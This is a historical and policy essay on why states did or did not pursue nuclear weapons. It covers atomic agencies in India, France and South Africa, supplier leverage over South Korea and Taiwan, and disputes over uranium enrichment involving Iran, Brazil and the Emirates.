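Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966, less than two weeks apart. Vikram Sarabhai, a physicist who had founded India's space programme, succeeded Bhabha that May. *Unfriendly guardians* (Ji 2021) uses records from the prime minister's office to show that the office favoured Sarabhai from the start, although his views on the nuclear programme differed sharply from Bhabha's.

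Sarabhai opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and ordered a halt to the project. In June 1966 he told reporters that a bomb without a full defence system would be a "paper tiger". Ramanna remembered him mocking Bhabha's low cost estimates by saying that you could ask the price of two yards of cloth, but nobody could produce them without a loom or a mill.

China had set off its third nuclear explosion only weeks earlier. Ministers told Parliament that they had expected further tests and had already assessed the danger with the service chiefs and atomic experts (Parliament of India, 1966). The Indian project therefore stopped while the foreign threat was growing, which is hard to explain by security alone. An agency head could evidently hold work back as well as push it forward. But the prime minister's office had chosen this agency head, and it could have chosen one of Bhabha's allies instead.

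Historians generally agree that scientists at Trombay had resumed designing an explosive by the late 1960s, despite Sarabhai's halt. According to a summary of a specialists' discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2021), the Trombay group was frustrated by tight budgets under Sarabhai, and Indira Gandhi, who had become prime minister in January 1966, was interested in a nuclear explosion very early on.

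### The 1974 explosion

After Sarabhai died in December 1971, members of the atomic establishment who supported an explosion lobbied Gandhi and allied with the defence laboratories, which could make the shaped explosives needed to compress the plutonium core. She approved the test at secret meetings early in 1974. The scientists who attended say that she asked no questions and gave no reasons.

Sagan thinks domestic motives mattered most in India's decision to carry out a nuclear explosion. Nobody asked the armed forces how a nuclear weapon would affect their war plans, and the foreign minister got 48 hours' notice. The atomic establishment badly needed a success, because its civilian power stations had run over budget and had safety problems. India also did not follow the explosion with a systematic weapons programme, which is odd if the purpose was to deter China.

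Others put more weight on foreign threats. Anil Kakodkar, who worked on the 1974 test as a young scientist and later headed the commission, said in StratNews Global's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Of May 1974 Was Triggered By Strategic, Scientific Calculations* that a big factor was the American decision to send the aircraft carrier Enterprise into the Bay of Bengal during the 1971 war with Pakistan. He also mentioned worldwide scientific interest in peaceful explosions. A former head of the commission has an interest in describing the decision as a national one, but the United States did send the carrier, and Gandhi was prime minister at the time. According to the Asian Review of Books' review, *Ploughshares and Swords*, Sarkar's book also traces the programme mainly to geopolitical insecurity.

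Bhabha lobbied for a bomb in 1964 but could not persuade a reluctant prime minister. Gandhi was interested, but no bomb was built while Sarabhai ran the agency. The explosion came when both the prime minister and the agency were willing, after a war that gave them an argument for it. The agency seems to have preserved the option of building a bomb and reduced the time it took, but there is little evidence that it created Gandhi's demand.

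Foreign help mattered a great deal to India's ability to build a bomb. Between 1955 and 1974, American laboratories trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers, and the plutonium in the 1974 device came from the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor. Ten years earlier, Time's *Bomb on a Bullock Cart* had called India's promise to Canada the only potential obstacle to a bomb. India got around that promise by calling the explosion peaceful.

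### France: plutonium before a decision

The French Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), founded in October 1945, is the best example of an atomic agency whose work ran ahead of the cabinet. Hecht (2019) writes in *Political Designs* that it was the only French public institution that did not answer to a particular ministry, and it escaped the usual financial controls. The Fourth Republic had more than twenty governments in twelve years. Scheinman concluded that this instability left the CEA's leaders free to shape atomic policy, and Hecht's study of the reactor designs supports his conclusion.

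The CEA's first scientific head, the Communist physicist Frédéric Joliot, said publicly in 1950 that he would not build an atomic bomb, and the government dismissed him after American protests. The next year Félix Gaillard, a junior minister who represented the government on the CEA's steering committee, urged the committee to plan on a larger scale. He said that parliament would approve 20 billion francs for industrial atomic energy more easily than 3 billion for basic research. Joliot's successor, Francis Perrin, and other scientists doubted that the CEA could manage so much.

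The committee nevertheless chose reactors that burned natural uranium, partly because France had uranium but no enrichment plant. It set a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium in five years. Officially this was fuel for future reactors, but Hecht found that almost everyone on the committee had the plutonium's military uses in mind. Parliament approved the plan in July 1952 with little debate, after shelving a Communist proposal to commit France to peaceful uses.

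Engineers then designed the machinery to serve the military purpose. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium becomes heavier isotopes that can make a bomb go off too early. At G2, a large reactor at Marcoule in southern France, the CEA therefore planned to remove each piece of fuel within 250 days, though a power company would have left it in much longer. The CEA also asked for a costly machine that could change the fuel while the reactor ran. G2 produced about 200 megawatts of heat but delivered at most about 25 megawatts of electricity. The national power company, Électricité de France, could add its generating equipment only if it did not interfere with plutonium production.

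The CEA's administrator, Pierre Guillaumat, also persuaded the defence ministry to pay for another plutonium reactor, which more than doubled the agency's funding. This is the clearest example of the budget motive, though secret weapons research was already under way by then. The G2 reactor was nearly finished in April 1958, when Gaillard, now prime minister, ordered a bomb test for early 1960. Driggs (1966), in a review of Scheinman's *Atomic Energy Policy in France Under the Fourth Republic*, describes Gaillard's decision as "implicit" in earlier programmes. Hecht judges that France could not have tested on time without the Marcoule reactors.

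Still, "lobby" is not quite the right word, because it suggests officials wearing down reluctant politicians. Gaillard was himself a politician, and he pushed hesitant scientists towards a larger programme and later signed the order. A few like-minded politicians and engineers went ahead while successive cabinets avoided the question. Some of the motive may also predate the agency. *The creation of the atomic energy commisariat* interprets the agency's founding as a sign that de Gaulle meant to win back France's rank by having the bomb.

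Foreign help explains very little here. The engineers Hecht interviewed said they had no access to British experience with similar reactors until work at Marcoule was well advanced.

### South Africa: a device without a military customer

South Africa's atomic agency came closest to creating the demand for nuclear weapons. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Board began preliminary research on nuclear explosives with the approval of the minister of mines. In May 1974 the board secretly tested a scale model without nuclear material. Prime Minister John Vorster approved a small number of real devices and a test site only after he knew the result.

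Officials later said nobody had consulted the armed forces about the design. The first device was too large for an aircraft to carry, and Armscor, the state arms company, had to redesign it after taking over the programme in 1978. Scientists from the board say they originally wanted explosives for mining, and that the nuclear and mining industries hoped to raise their standing abroad. This fits the "can-do mentality" that policymakers later described.

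The people who gave those accounts had reason to prefer an innocent beginning, just as President F. W. de Klerk, who revealed the weapons in 1993, had reason to blame the Soviet Union. The device's unwieldiness is better evidence that the military did not order it, since the military would have asked for a bomb that fitted its aircraft.

The Cubans reached Angola too late to explain Vorster's 1974 decision, but the fall of the Portuguese dictatorship that April may have influenced it. After army officers in Lisbon overthrew the regime, Portugal prepared to leave Angola and Mozambique, which had shielded South Africa to the north. The Portuguese collapse doesn't explain the board's work in 1971, but it may explain why Vorster accepted what the board offered him.

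American help included training for many of the board's engineers and a research reactor that started up in 1965. The uranium for the bombs came from South Africa's own enrichment plant, so foreign help contributed more to the scientists' skills and confidence than to the bomb material.

### Argentina and Sweden: powerful agencies, no bomb

Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission met nearly all the conditions in Sagan's mechanism. Naval officers ran it for most of the period from 1952 to 1983, often under military governments. It had wide autonomy and nationalist backing, and it secretly built an enrichment plant that the government announced in November 1983. Argentina also refused to join the NPT, and Singh and Way list the country as pursuing weapons from 1978.

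Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that no Argentine government tried to build a bomb. In his account, leaders want the bomb when they combine fierce national pride with fear of a particular enemy. Argentina's leaders were proud but did not fear Brazil in that way. They wanted a nuclear industry that no foreign supplier could control, and they saw the NPT as an attempt by the great powers to keep other countries down. The atomic energy commission's engineers also wanted an independent industry, so they preferred natural-uranium reactors, which also suit a weapons programme.

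The secret enrichment plant alone does not settle whether Hymans is right. A government that wanted the option of building a bomb would have built such a plant, but a government that distrusted its suppliers would also have had reason to hide it until it worked. Records of an order to design a weapon, or of work on explosive lenses, would be much better evidence that the government sought a bomb, but no such records have come to light on the scale known from India or South Africa.

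Argentina's atomic agency did not produce a bomb. If Hymans is right, its scientists lobbied hard for budgets and autonomy but not for weapons. Some people did want weapons if Singh and Way are right, but they did not get their way. Sagan notes that losing the Falklands War to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 should have strengthened supporters of a bomb, but the civilian governments that followed depended on banks and exporters who wanted foreign markets and disliked costly state projects.

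In Sweden the resistance came from electricity companies. The planners who wanted the civilian programme to provide both electricity and weapons plutonium had chosen heavy-water reactors that burned Swedish uranium. The state company AB Atomenergi built a small reactor of this kind at Ågesta, near Stockholm, in the early 1960s. Private power companies doubted that the design would ever be cheap. In 1965 a group of them ordered a light-water reactor for Oskarshamn instead, and the state power board also chose light-water reactors a few years later. The large heavy-water station at Marviken was abandoned in 1970 before it produced any power.

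The utilities objected to the price of the reactors and were not campaigning against the bomb. But their choice, which they could make because another supplier was selling a cheaper reactor, removed much of the civilian reason for building plants that could also supply plutonium. A weapon would then have needed its own reactors and its own budget. Politics also played a part, since the governing Social Democrats were deeply divided over the bomb and parliament had already limited what defence researchers could do. The utilities more clearly limited the country's capacity to build a weapon than its desire for one.

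### How much foreign help built the lobby

The histories of France, Argentina and India do not support a simple rule that more foreign help produces a stronger lobby for weapons. The French agency went furthest toward a bomb before its government had decided to build one, yet it received the least foreign help. Argentina bought large power reactors from West Germany and Canada and did not build a bomb. India's agency began with private Indian money, then grew much larger with foreign help, which included the reactor it needed for its nuclear explosion.

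These cases give some support to the earlier suggestion that an atomic agency turns to weapons work when its power stations disappoint. India's agency did so, while Argentina's commission opened its first power station in 1974 and could justify its budget without weapons. South Africa does not fit this pattern, because its board was pleased with its progress in enrichment when it turned to explosives. The idea needs testing on more countries.

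The historical evidence is also skewed, because historians tend to write about the atomic agencies that proposed a bomb. Most of the countries that signed early cooperation agreements with the United States never started a weapons programme, though many had an atomic agency of some kind. Miller's result for power stations makes it unlikely that lobbying by these agencies had a strong effect in general, but it would not reveal lobbying that succeeded in only two or three countries. The best check would be the papers of agencies that had the necessary skills but never proposed a bomb, which historians have had much less reason to look for.

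## Did the threat of losing civilian help hold states back?

The best argument that sharing civilian technology slowed the spread of nuclear weapons is that governments came to depend on foreign reactors, credit and fuel, which suppliers could threaten to withhold. This dependence could restrain even a government whose leaders or atomic agency still wanted a bomb. Miller combines it with closer outside scrutiny to explain why countries with nuclear power stations have not sought weapons significantly more often than others.

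### Detection and sanctions in the figures

To test detection, Miller used declassified American intelligence assessments collected by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, who judged whether each was accurate about a country's weapons programme. Sixty of the assessments covered fifteen countries on his list of states pursuing weapons. The counts and the middle column here are calculated from his percentages.

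| Country's power reactors | Programme underestimated | About right | Programme overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or under construction (27 assessments) | 4 (14.8%) | 10 (37%) | 13 (48.1%) |
| None (33 assessments) | 17 (51.5%) | 11 (33%) | 5 (15.2%) |

American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a country that had power reactors, but they were hardly more accurate about it, because most of their errors were overestimates. Reactors seem to have made them more suspicious. Suspicion may be enough to bring pressure on a government, so the result still gives Miller some support. But it is fragile, because the difference in underestimates is no longer statistically significant if he counts only reactors already running, and many of the sixty assessments concern the same few countries. Miller also warns that officials do not choose at random which assessments to declassify.

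His second test covers every year from 1945 to 2000 in which a country was pursuing weapons. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of those years, compared with 8.9 per cent for the others. The gap remained after he allowed for the period and for whether the country was an American ally or adversary.

This shows that sanctions fell more often on countries with reactors, but not that they did more harm there or that fear of them deterred any government. Miller concedes that American sanctions on their own have rarely ended a weapons programme, though they may have slowed some. When a threat of sanctions works, no sanctions follow, so the evidence for it has to come from cases where governments backed down. Miller's main examples are Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea, which he calls easy cases for his argument because all four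 were friendly to the United States.

### South Korea and the French plant

President Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb for security reasons that had little to do with electricity. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. According to Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, Park came to doubt that Washington would defend his country, and he launched a secret weapons effort called Project 890. By late 1974 American officials knew that Seoul was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. They later calculated that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

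South Korea had no working nuclear power station at the time, as its first, Kori-1, did not open until 1978. It was seeking American credit for a second, Kori-2, and negotiating for a Canadian heavy-water reactor. With so much still undelivered, it was highly vulnerable to threats to withhold civilian help.

Canada used this threat first, by making its reactor sale depend on South Korea ratifying the NPT. Park agreed in March 1975, and Canadian diplomats believed the sale was the main reason. Ratification brought a legal commitment and inspections, but the Wilson Center's *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* finds that Park's government did not regard it as the end of its military plans and kept negotiating with France.

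Washington then tried to stop the plant itself. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* informed Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in 1975 that officials wanted to warn Seoul that its plans could jeopardise an American loan for Kori-2. In September South Korea's acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused to cancel the plant, saying that it was for study and research and that Japan was doing the same thing. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, American officials then proposed threatening to withdraw the administration's request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2 if Seoul went ahead. They advised against breaking existing fuel contracts or openly threatening the alliance.

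According to The Korea Times (2008), Washington also told Seoul that it could have the Canadian reactor if it gave up the French plant. In October South Korea's ambassador conceded that cancellation "might be necessary" if the Americans insisted.

France did little to protect the sale. Burr quotes a senior French nuclear official as saying that there was not much money in reprocessing and that Paris would accept cancellation if the French contractor got its costs back. Kissinger wrote in a State Department cable that Washington was not trying to push French firms out of the market for reactors and fuel. Seoul dropped the purchase early in 1976, formally suspended its weapons programme that December, and got both reactors.

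It is hard to say how much the reactors mattered compared with the alliance. Washington first threatened to withhold civilian help, and Seoul resisted. Histories of the talks report that in December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked whether South Korea would risk its whole partnership with the United States, including its security. Seoul gave way within weeks. In May 1976 Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review every part of the relationship if the weapons work continued. This sequence suggests that the alliance mattered more, but the loan was still significant. Miller cites the political scientist Etel Solingen, who thought that losing American equipment and fuel could have stalled the South Korean economy after the oil crisis of 1973.

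### Taiwan, twice

Taiwan's military controlled its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which had a Canadian-supplied research reactor of the same family as India's CIRUS and secretly built a small reprocessing laboratory. After IAEA inspectors found signs of weapons-related work, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo pledged in September 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess used fuel, as The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) recounts.

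In 1977, after the pledge, officials learned of a concealed exit from the reactor's fuel pond, through which the institute could have removed fuel unseen. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the State Department demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, redirect its research towards electric power and agree on what to do with its used fuel. It also drafted the reply it wanted from Chiang. He accepted the basic demands in April. President Carter's national security adviser then reported that Taiwan had closed the laboratory and a separate heavy-water reactor project, according to the Taipei Times (2007).

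The evidence that civilian supply mattered is more direct for Taiwan than for South Korea. Taiwan imported more than 80 per cent of its energy. Miller cites an account of a 1977 meeting at which most officials said that Taiwan had to accept the American terms, because nuclear power would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The account comes from a master's thesis, so it is weaker evidence than the South Korean documents, but the officials' forecast of nuclear power's share was right.

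Taiwan was still slow to comply. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes secret American confrontations with Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978. In one State Department cable, officials complained that after 15 months Taiwan had made too little progress in redirecting the institute's facilities, including a laboratory designed to produce plutonium metal.

Ten years later Taiwan tried again. In 1987 the institute began building a small plutonium separation plant. By then Taiwan had six American-designed power reactors, which supplied about half of its electricity, and the United States had recognised the government in Beijing and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. The institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, had been informing the CIA, and he left for the United States in January 1988. Under American pressure Taiwan dismantled the plant and permanently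 shut down the research reactor.

Dependence on foreign fuel did not deter Taiwan from making another attempt in 1987, when it was far more dependent than in 1976 but had also lost its defence treaty with the United States. Dependence may explain why Taiwan gave in so quickly once it was caught, but its power stations played little part in its detection. Inspectors found the irregularities of the 1970s at a research reactor, and Miller's definition of an energy programme excludes research reactors. In 1988, the evidence came from a spy.

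### Sweden's cheaper fuel

The United States did not have to threaten Sweden. American policy in 1960 was to discourage a Swedish bomb, but Swedish planners were also facing other obstacles. Miller, drawing on the historian Thomas Jonter, explains that Sweden's power reactors used heavy water bought from the United States, so making weapons plutonium in them would have violated the spirit of the two countries' cooperation agreement. Sweden would also have needed a reprocessing plant, which its small power programme could not justify economically until about 1975.

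By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors would be cheaper. Washington was keeping the price of enriched uranium low to attract countries to that design, and the fuel came with American safeguards. Jonter argues that Sweden's growing reliance on American technology gave Washington leverage against a Swedish bomb.

Fuel dependence cannot have started Sweden's retreat from the weapons option, because political opposition to a Swedish bomb came before the first order for a large light-water reactor. It probably made the retreat harder to reverse. The American offer also worked differently from the pressure on Seoul. It drew the power companies away from heavy-water reactors, and so raised C, the cost of a bomb, at least as much as L, the loss if others found out, whereas most civilian help lowered C.

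Something similar happened in Japan. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even discussing a bomb, because it might endanger their plans to reprocess used fuel. Fear of losing foreign cooperation led a domestic lobby to oppose weapons.

### Safeguards on everything a buyer owns

For most of the 1970s, a country outside the NPT could buy a power station under safeguards and run an uninspected plant beside it. In 1978 Congress closed this gap for American sales with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which allowed exports only to countries with safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied.

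India's case soon showed that the new American condition was weak without other suppliers' support. When India refused it, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. France took over the supply in 1982, and India kept its uninspected plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the American condition in 1992, after which a country that refused it would lose nearly every seller at once.

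By then the rule affected few countries. NPT members already accepted safeguards on everything, and in 1991 South Africa had joined the treaty and Argentina and Brazil had agreed to full inspection. The main holdouts were India, Israel and Pakistan, which already had bombs or the means to make them. Suppliers later relaxed the rule for India and Pakistan. The group exempted India in 2008, and China has continued to sell reactors to Pakistan. A government considering a bomb today could reasonably conclude that the penalty would weaken once it had built one.

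### What the pressure left in place

The threat of losing civilian help can stop a government from pursuing a bomb without changing how much its leaders want one. If they still want one, signs of it should appear when the threat weakens or an enemy becomes more dangerous.

Taiwan is the clearest example, because the same institute tried again a decade later. Chiang, who had made the 1970s pledges, was president by then, although how much he knew about the new plant is disputed.

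South Korean interest returned too. In 2004 Seoul admitted that its scientists had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA. It said the scientists had acted without authorisation. The amounts were far too small for a weapon. A more public debate followed North Korea's nuclear tests. Burr cites South Korean estimates from 2016 and 2017 that the country could make a testable device in six to nine months. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat worsened. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) compares his government's doubts about American protection with Park's.

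This demand may be a response to a new threat rather than a continuation of Park's. Either way, civilian benefits did not prevent it. South Korea has more than twenty power reactors and exports them, so few countries have gained more from the NPT's civilian bargain. In April 2023 the United States gave South Korea a larger part in planning for the use of American nuclear weapons, which addressed the fear behind the debate in a way that reactors would not have.

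### Where the hold has weakened

American pressure also kept Pakistan from getting a French reprocessing plant, but Pakistan had less to lose, with no American troops and only one power reactor. When Canada cut off the reactor's fuel, Pakistani engineers learned to make their own. The government turned to centrifuges, and Washington waived its sanctions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it needed Pakistan's help. According to Miller, the threat also failed in South Africa, whose leaders thought that sanctions would continue because of apartheid whether or not they gave up the bomb, so they had little reason to comply.

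America's position as a supplier has also declined. The Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), written by a bipartisan task force, reports that China and Russia led about 84 per cent of new reactor projects worldwide in early 2025, while American firms were building no reactors. Almost half of those projects were China's own domestic reactors, so the figure overstates the two countries' share of exports. Russia offers generous loans, construction, fuel and removal of the used fuel, with no conditions beyond those of the IAEA and the suppliers' group. In *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues had warned that Washington would be less able to threaten a cut-off if it had fewer customers.

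Customers who buy everything from Russia are still dependent, perhaps more so than South Korea was in 1975. It is unclear whether Moscow would use that leverage against a friendly government. The Soviet Union did, controlling its allies' programmes through fuel supply and safeguards. The task force now sees Russia, China and the United States all making exceptions for their friends.

Advocates of reviving American reactor exports credit the country's role as a supplier with helping to persuade Taiwan and South Korea to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Miller also favours more exports, but adds that the United States has other means of pressure, including trade, finance, military aid and security commitments. He points to Iran, which negotiated under sanctions that went far beyond nuclear trade. This is a sensible reply to worries about market share, but it weakens the case for sharing civilian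 technology as a restraint, because a supplier that can apply pressure in other ways gains less by selling reactors.

The task force thinks that, apart from Iran, the countries most likely to seek a bomb in the near future are American allies and partners. Officials and commentators in Seoul, Warsaw and Berlin have discussed alternatives to American protection, though the task force found no public evidence that any of their governments had decided to build weapons. Washington stopped Park partly by putting its protection in doubt, and that threat works less well on a government that already expects to lose American protection.

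## Why did states insist on enriching when fuel was on offer?

Since the 1970s, governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have repeatedly offered other countries guaranteed fuel if they do not enrich uranium at home. These offers closely test the satisfaction premise, because imported fuel works as well in a power station as fuel made at home. A state that wants only electricity should therefore usually accept, and one that refuses wants something more, though not necessarily a bomb.

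Most states have in practice accepted the offer of fuel, without signing anything. Fewer than half of the countries with nuclear power enrich uranium at home, and most of the others have never tried. But many of the countries that accepted had little interest in a bomb to begin with, so the refusals are more informative.

### When does an enrichment plant pay?

A 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor uses about 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, which takes roughly 130,000 units of separative work to produce. Some costs of enrichment, such as developing a centrifuge and training people to build it, hardly depend on the size of the plant. If these fixed costs are F a year, each unit costs a further v, and foreign suppliers charge p per unit, a domestic plant is cheaper than importing once the country needs more than F ÷ (p − v) units a year.

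The table assumes, with invented but plausible numbers, that F is $150 million and v is $70.

| Foreign price per unit | Units a year needed to break even | Large reactors needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5 million | about 38 |
| $150 | 1.9 million | about 14 |
| $200 | 1.2 million | about 9 |

The real price of enrichment fell below $50 in the late 2010s, when a plant with these costs would never have recovered them, and rose above $150 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The number of reactors needed to justify a plant therefore varies with the price, but one or two is far too few.

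A government might accept the loss to secure its fuel supply. Enrichment at $150 a unit adds only about a quarter of a cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, so even an inefficient enrichment plant would not make electricity much more expensive. But storing fuel is cheaper. At mid-2020s prices, a year's enriched uranium for one reactor costs roughly $70 million, so a three-year reserve costs about as much as the plant's fixed expenses for 17 months.

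A plant that is too small to be economic can still be large enough for weapons. It takes about 5,000 units of separative work to turn natural uranium into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A plant large enough to fuel a single reactor could make material for about 25 bombs a year.

| Country | Reactors that need enriched fuel | Separative work needed a year | Position on enrichment in late 2026 |
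|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1 | 130,000 | Refuses to give it up |
| Brazil | 2 | 250,000 | Enriches part of its own fuel |
| Saudi Arabia | None (2 planned) | 360,000 if built | May enrich if joint studies support it |
| United Arab Emirates | 4 | 730,000 | Renounced it in 2009 |
| South Korea | More than 20 | About 3 million | Wants American consent to do it |

South Korea is the only one of the five with a good commercial case for enriching. The Emirates gave up enrichment, although their reactors need about as much of it as the reactors of Iran, Brazil and Saudi Arabia would combined. The size of a country's nuclear industry evidently doesn't explain whether it insists on enriching.

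### Iran before its plants came to light

Iran's resistance to foreign control of its fuel began under the shah, an American ally. His plan for 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power was large enough to justify an enrichment plant. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes how American negotiators tried between 1974 and 1978 to stop Iran from reprocessing used fuel on its own. They suggested a plant that Iran would own jointly with other countries. The American ambassador reported that Iranians saw this as a way to impose international control and thought it absurd in a region with so little economic cooperation. Henry Kissinger supported such plants in public but privately called the idea a "fraud", since the host could expel its foreign partners.

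In 1976 the United States offered to buy back the used fuel, and would have let Iran reprocess it if the United States chose not to buy. Iran refused that too. Iran became more flexible after Jimmy Carter took office, and in August 1978 negotiators initialled a text that barred it from reprocessing American-supplied fuel at home, but neither Carter nor the Shah signed it before the revolution.

Iran had chosen to buy into a foreign enrichment plant. In the mid-1970s it acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent about $1 billion towards building its plant. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme and stopped paying. It later asked for enriched uranium, but France refused to deliver it. The two governments settled in 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest. Iran kept its stake but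 has never received any uranium from the plant.

Iranian officials often cite Eurodif as proof that foreign guarantees are worthless. Iran broke the contract first, which makes the example weaker than they suggest, but the case still shows that a customer can own part of a plant abroad and get nothing from it after a political rupture. The United States also stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor it had built in Tehran, and the West German firm building the Bushehr power station never resumed work.

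Distrust alone does not explain Iran's enrichment programme. Iran secretly started developing centrifuges in 1985, when it had no power reactor that needed fuel, and obtained designs from A. Q. Khan's network. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002.

### Offers to Iran, 2005 to 2015

In August 2005 Britain, France and Germany offered Iran assured fuel supplies if it promised not to build enrichment or reprocessing plants. Iran rejected the offer within days. Russia then proposed an enrichment plant on Russian soil that Iran would partly own, but without access to the centrifuges. For Iran this closely resembled Eurodif. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had already invited foreign companies to become partners in enrichment inside Iran. In February 2006 Iranian officials announced an agreement in principle with Russia, but they insisted on keeping some enrichment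 research at home, and the talks failed. That April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power stations.

Russia had separately agreed to fuel Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power station, and to take back the used fuel. In 2007 Russia held up the first delivery, officially because of late payments, though some Western and Iranian officials thought it was pressing Iran over enrichment. The fuel arrived within a year. The delay gave Iran some reason to distrust Russia, but Iran's own plants produced far too little to replace the Russian fuel.

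The 2009 and 2010 proposals concerned Tehran's research reactor, which makes medical isotopes and needed about 120 kilograms of fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent. Under a plan drawn up at the IAEA in October 2009, Iran would have sent 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium abroad, roughly three-quarters of its stock, and received the fuel in return. For some months, Iran would have had too little uranium left for a bomb. Iran wanted the fuel first and did not accept the plan.

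In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to sign a declaration offering the same 1,200 kilograms, to be stored in Turkey. By then this was only about half of Iran's stock, and Iran had started enriching to 20 per cent itself. The United States and its partners rejected the deal, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June. The declaration shows that Iran was willing to trade uranium for fuel, but it affirmed a right to enrich and did not require Iran to stop.

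The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers succeeded partly because it dropped the demand that Iran stop enriching. Iran accepted closer inspection and limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It was limited to 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges for ten years, to enrichment of 3.67 per cent for fifteen, and to a stock of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Those centrifuges could do about 4,500 units of separative work a year, less than 4 per cent of what the Bushehr power reactor needed, but enough to make material for one bomb from natural uranium in a little over a year.

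IAEA inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits until after President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Iran began exceeding them in July 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level no power station uses. So Iran accepted restraint when it could keep some enrichment, and the United States broke the agreement.

### Iran since 2025

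In spring 2025 American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its Arab neighbours. According to press reports, the United States proposed that Iran eventually give up its own enrichment. Iran was willing to discuss a consortium if the plant was on its territory, but did not want it to replace its own programme. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed the main enrichment sites nine days later.

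By late 2026, after another war and a failed ceasefire, the United States and Iran still disagreed about enrichment. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, writes that the White House called its opposition to enrichment in Iran a "red line" in April, but that in May Trump was willing to consider a 20-year suspension. On 9 November she cited a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington had accepted a Pakistani and Qatari proposal. Under the proposal, Iran would be allowed to enrich to 3.67 per cent at home, the 2015 limit. It would dilute its 60 per cent uranium and receive between $6 billion and $9 billion of its frozen funds.

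Later statements from both governments were inconsistent with that report. *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Iran's foreign ministry said on 15 November that it would not suspend or reduce enrichment for the sake of an agreement. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, also relying on Al Arabiya, described an American demand for written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment.

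Iran's stockpile is a separate obstacle. Báo Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'* cites an IAEA estimate of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and a Russian offer to take it. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was willing to negotiate about the material but not to send it abroad. He also asked what an agreement would be worth if the other side broke it within two months and the war resumed. Guaranteed fuel does not address that worry about being attacked.

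### Brazil buys the whole fuel cycle

The United States had refused to sell Brazil enrichment technology, and in 1974 it stopped signing new contracts to supply enriched uranium. Brazil's military government turned to West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to supply between two and eight reactors and plants for enrichment and reprocessing. It was the first sale of the complete fuel cycle. According to a CIA report that Cleary quotes, Brazil chose West Germany mainly because it would provide an enrichment plant.

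Brazil had a recent, specific reason to distrust American fuel supplies. Cleary also finds that its government greatly overestimated future demand for electricity, valued the independence and prestige of making its own fuel, and wanted to overtake Argentina. The Ford administration got safeguards written into Brazil's deal with West Germany but would not risk relations with the West Germans to stop it.

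Brazil got little enrichment from the contract because the German process, which forced uranium gas through curved nozzles, performed poorly. The navy meanwhile developed centrifuges in a secret programme outside safeguards, and in 1987 Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium. The secrecy suggests that some officers wanted a weapons option, and the navy also wanted fuel for a submarine. Brazil accepted full inspection in the 1990s without giving up the centrifuges, and it has not built a bomb. Its commercial plant at Resende, opened in 2006, still covers only part of the needs of the country's two reactors, which is a poor result for an electricity programme.

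### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a state accepting foreign fuel instead of enriching its own. It gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, terms that American officials came to call the "gold standard". It then bought four South Korean reactors and signed fuel contracts with several foreign suppliers.

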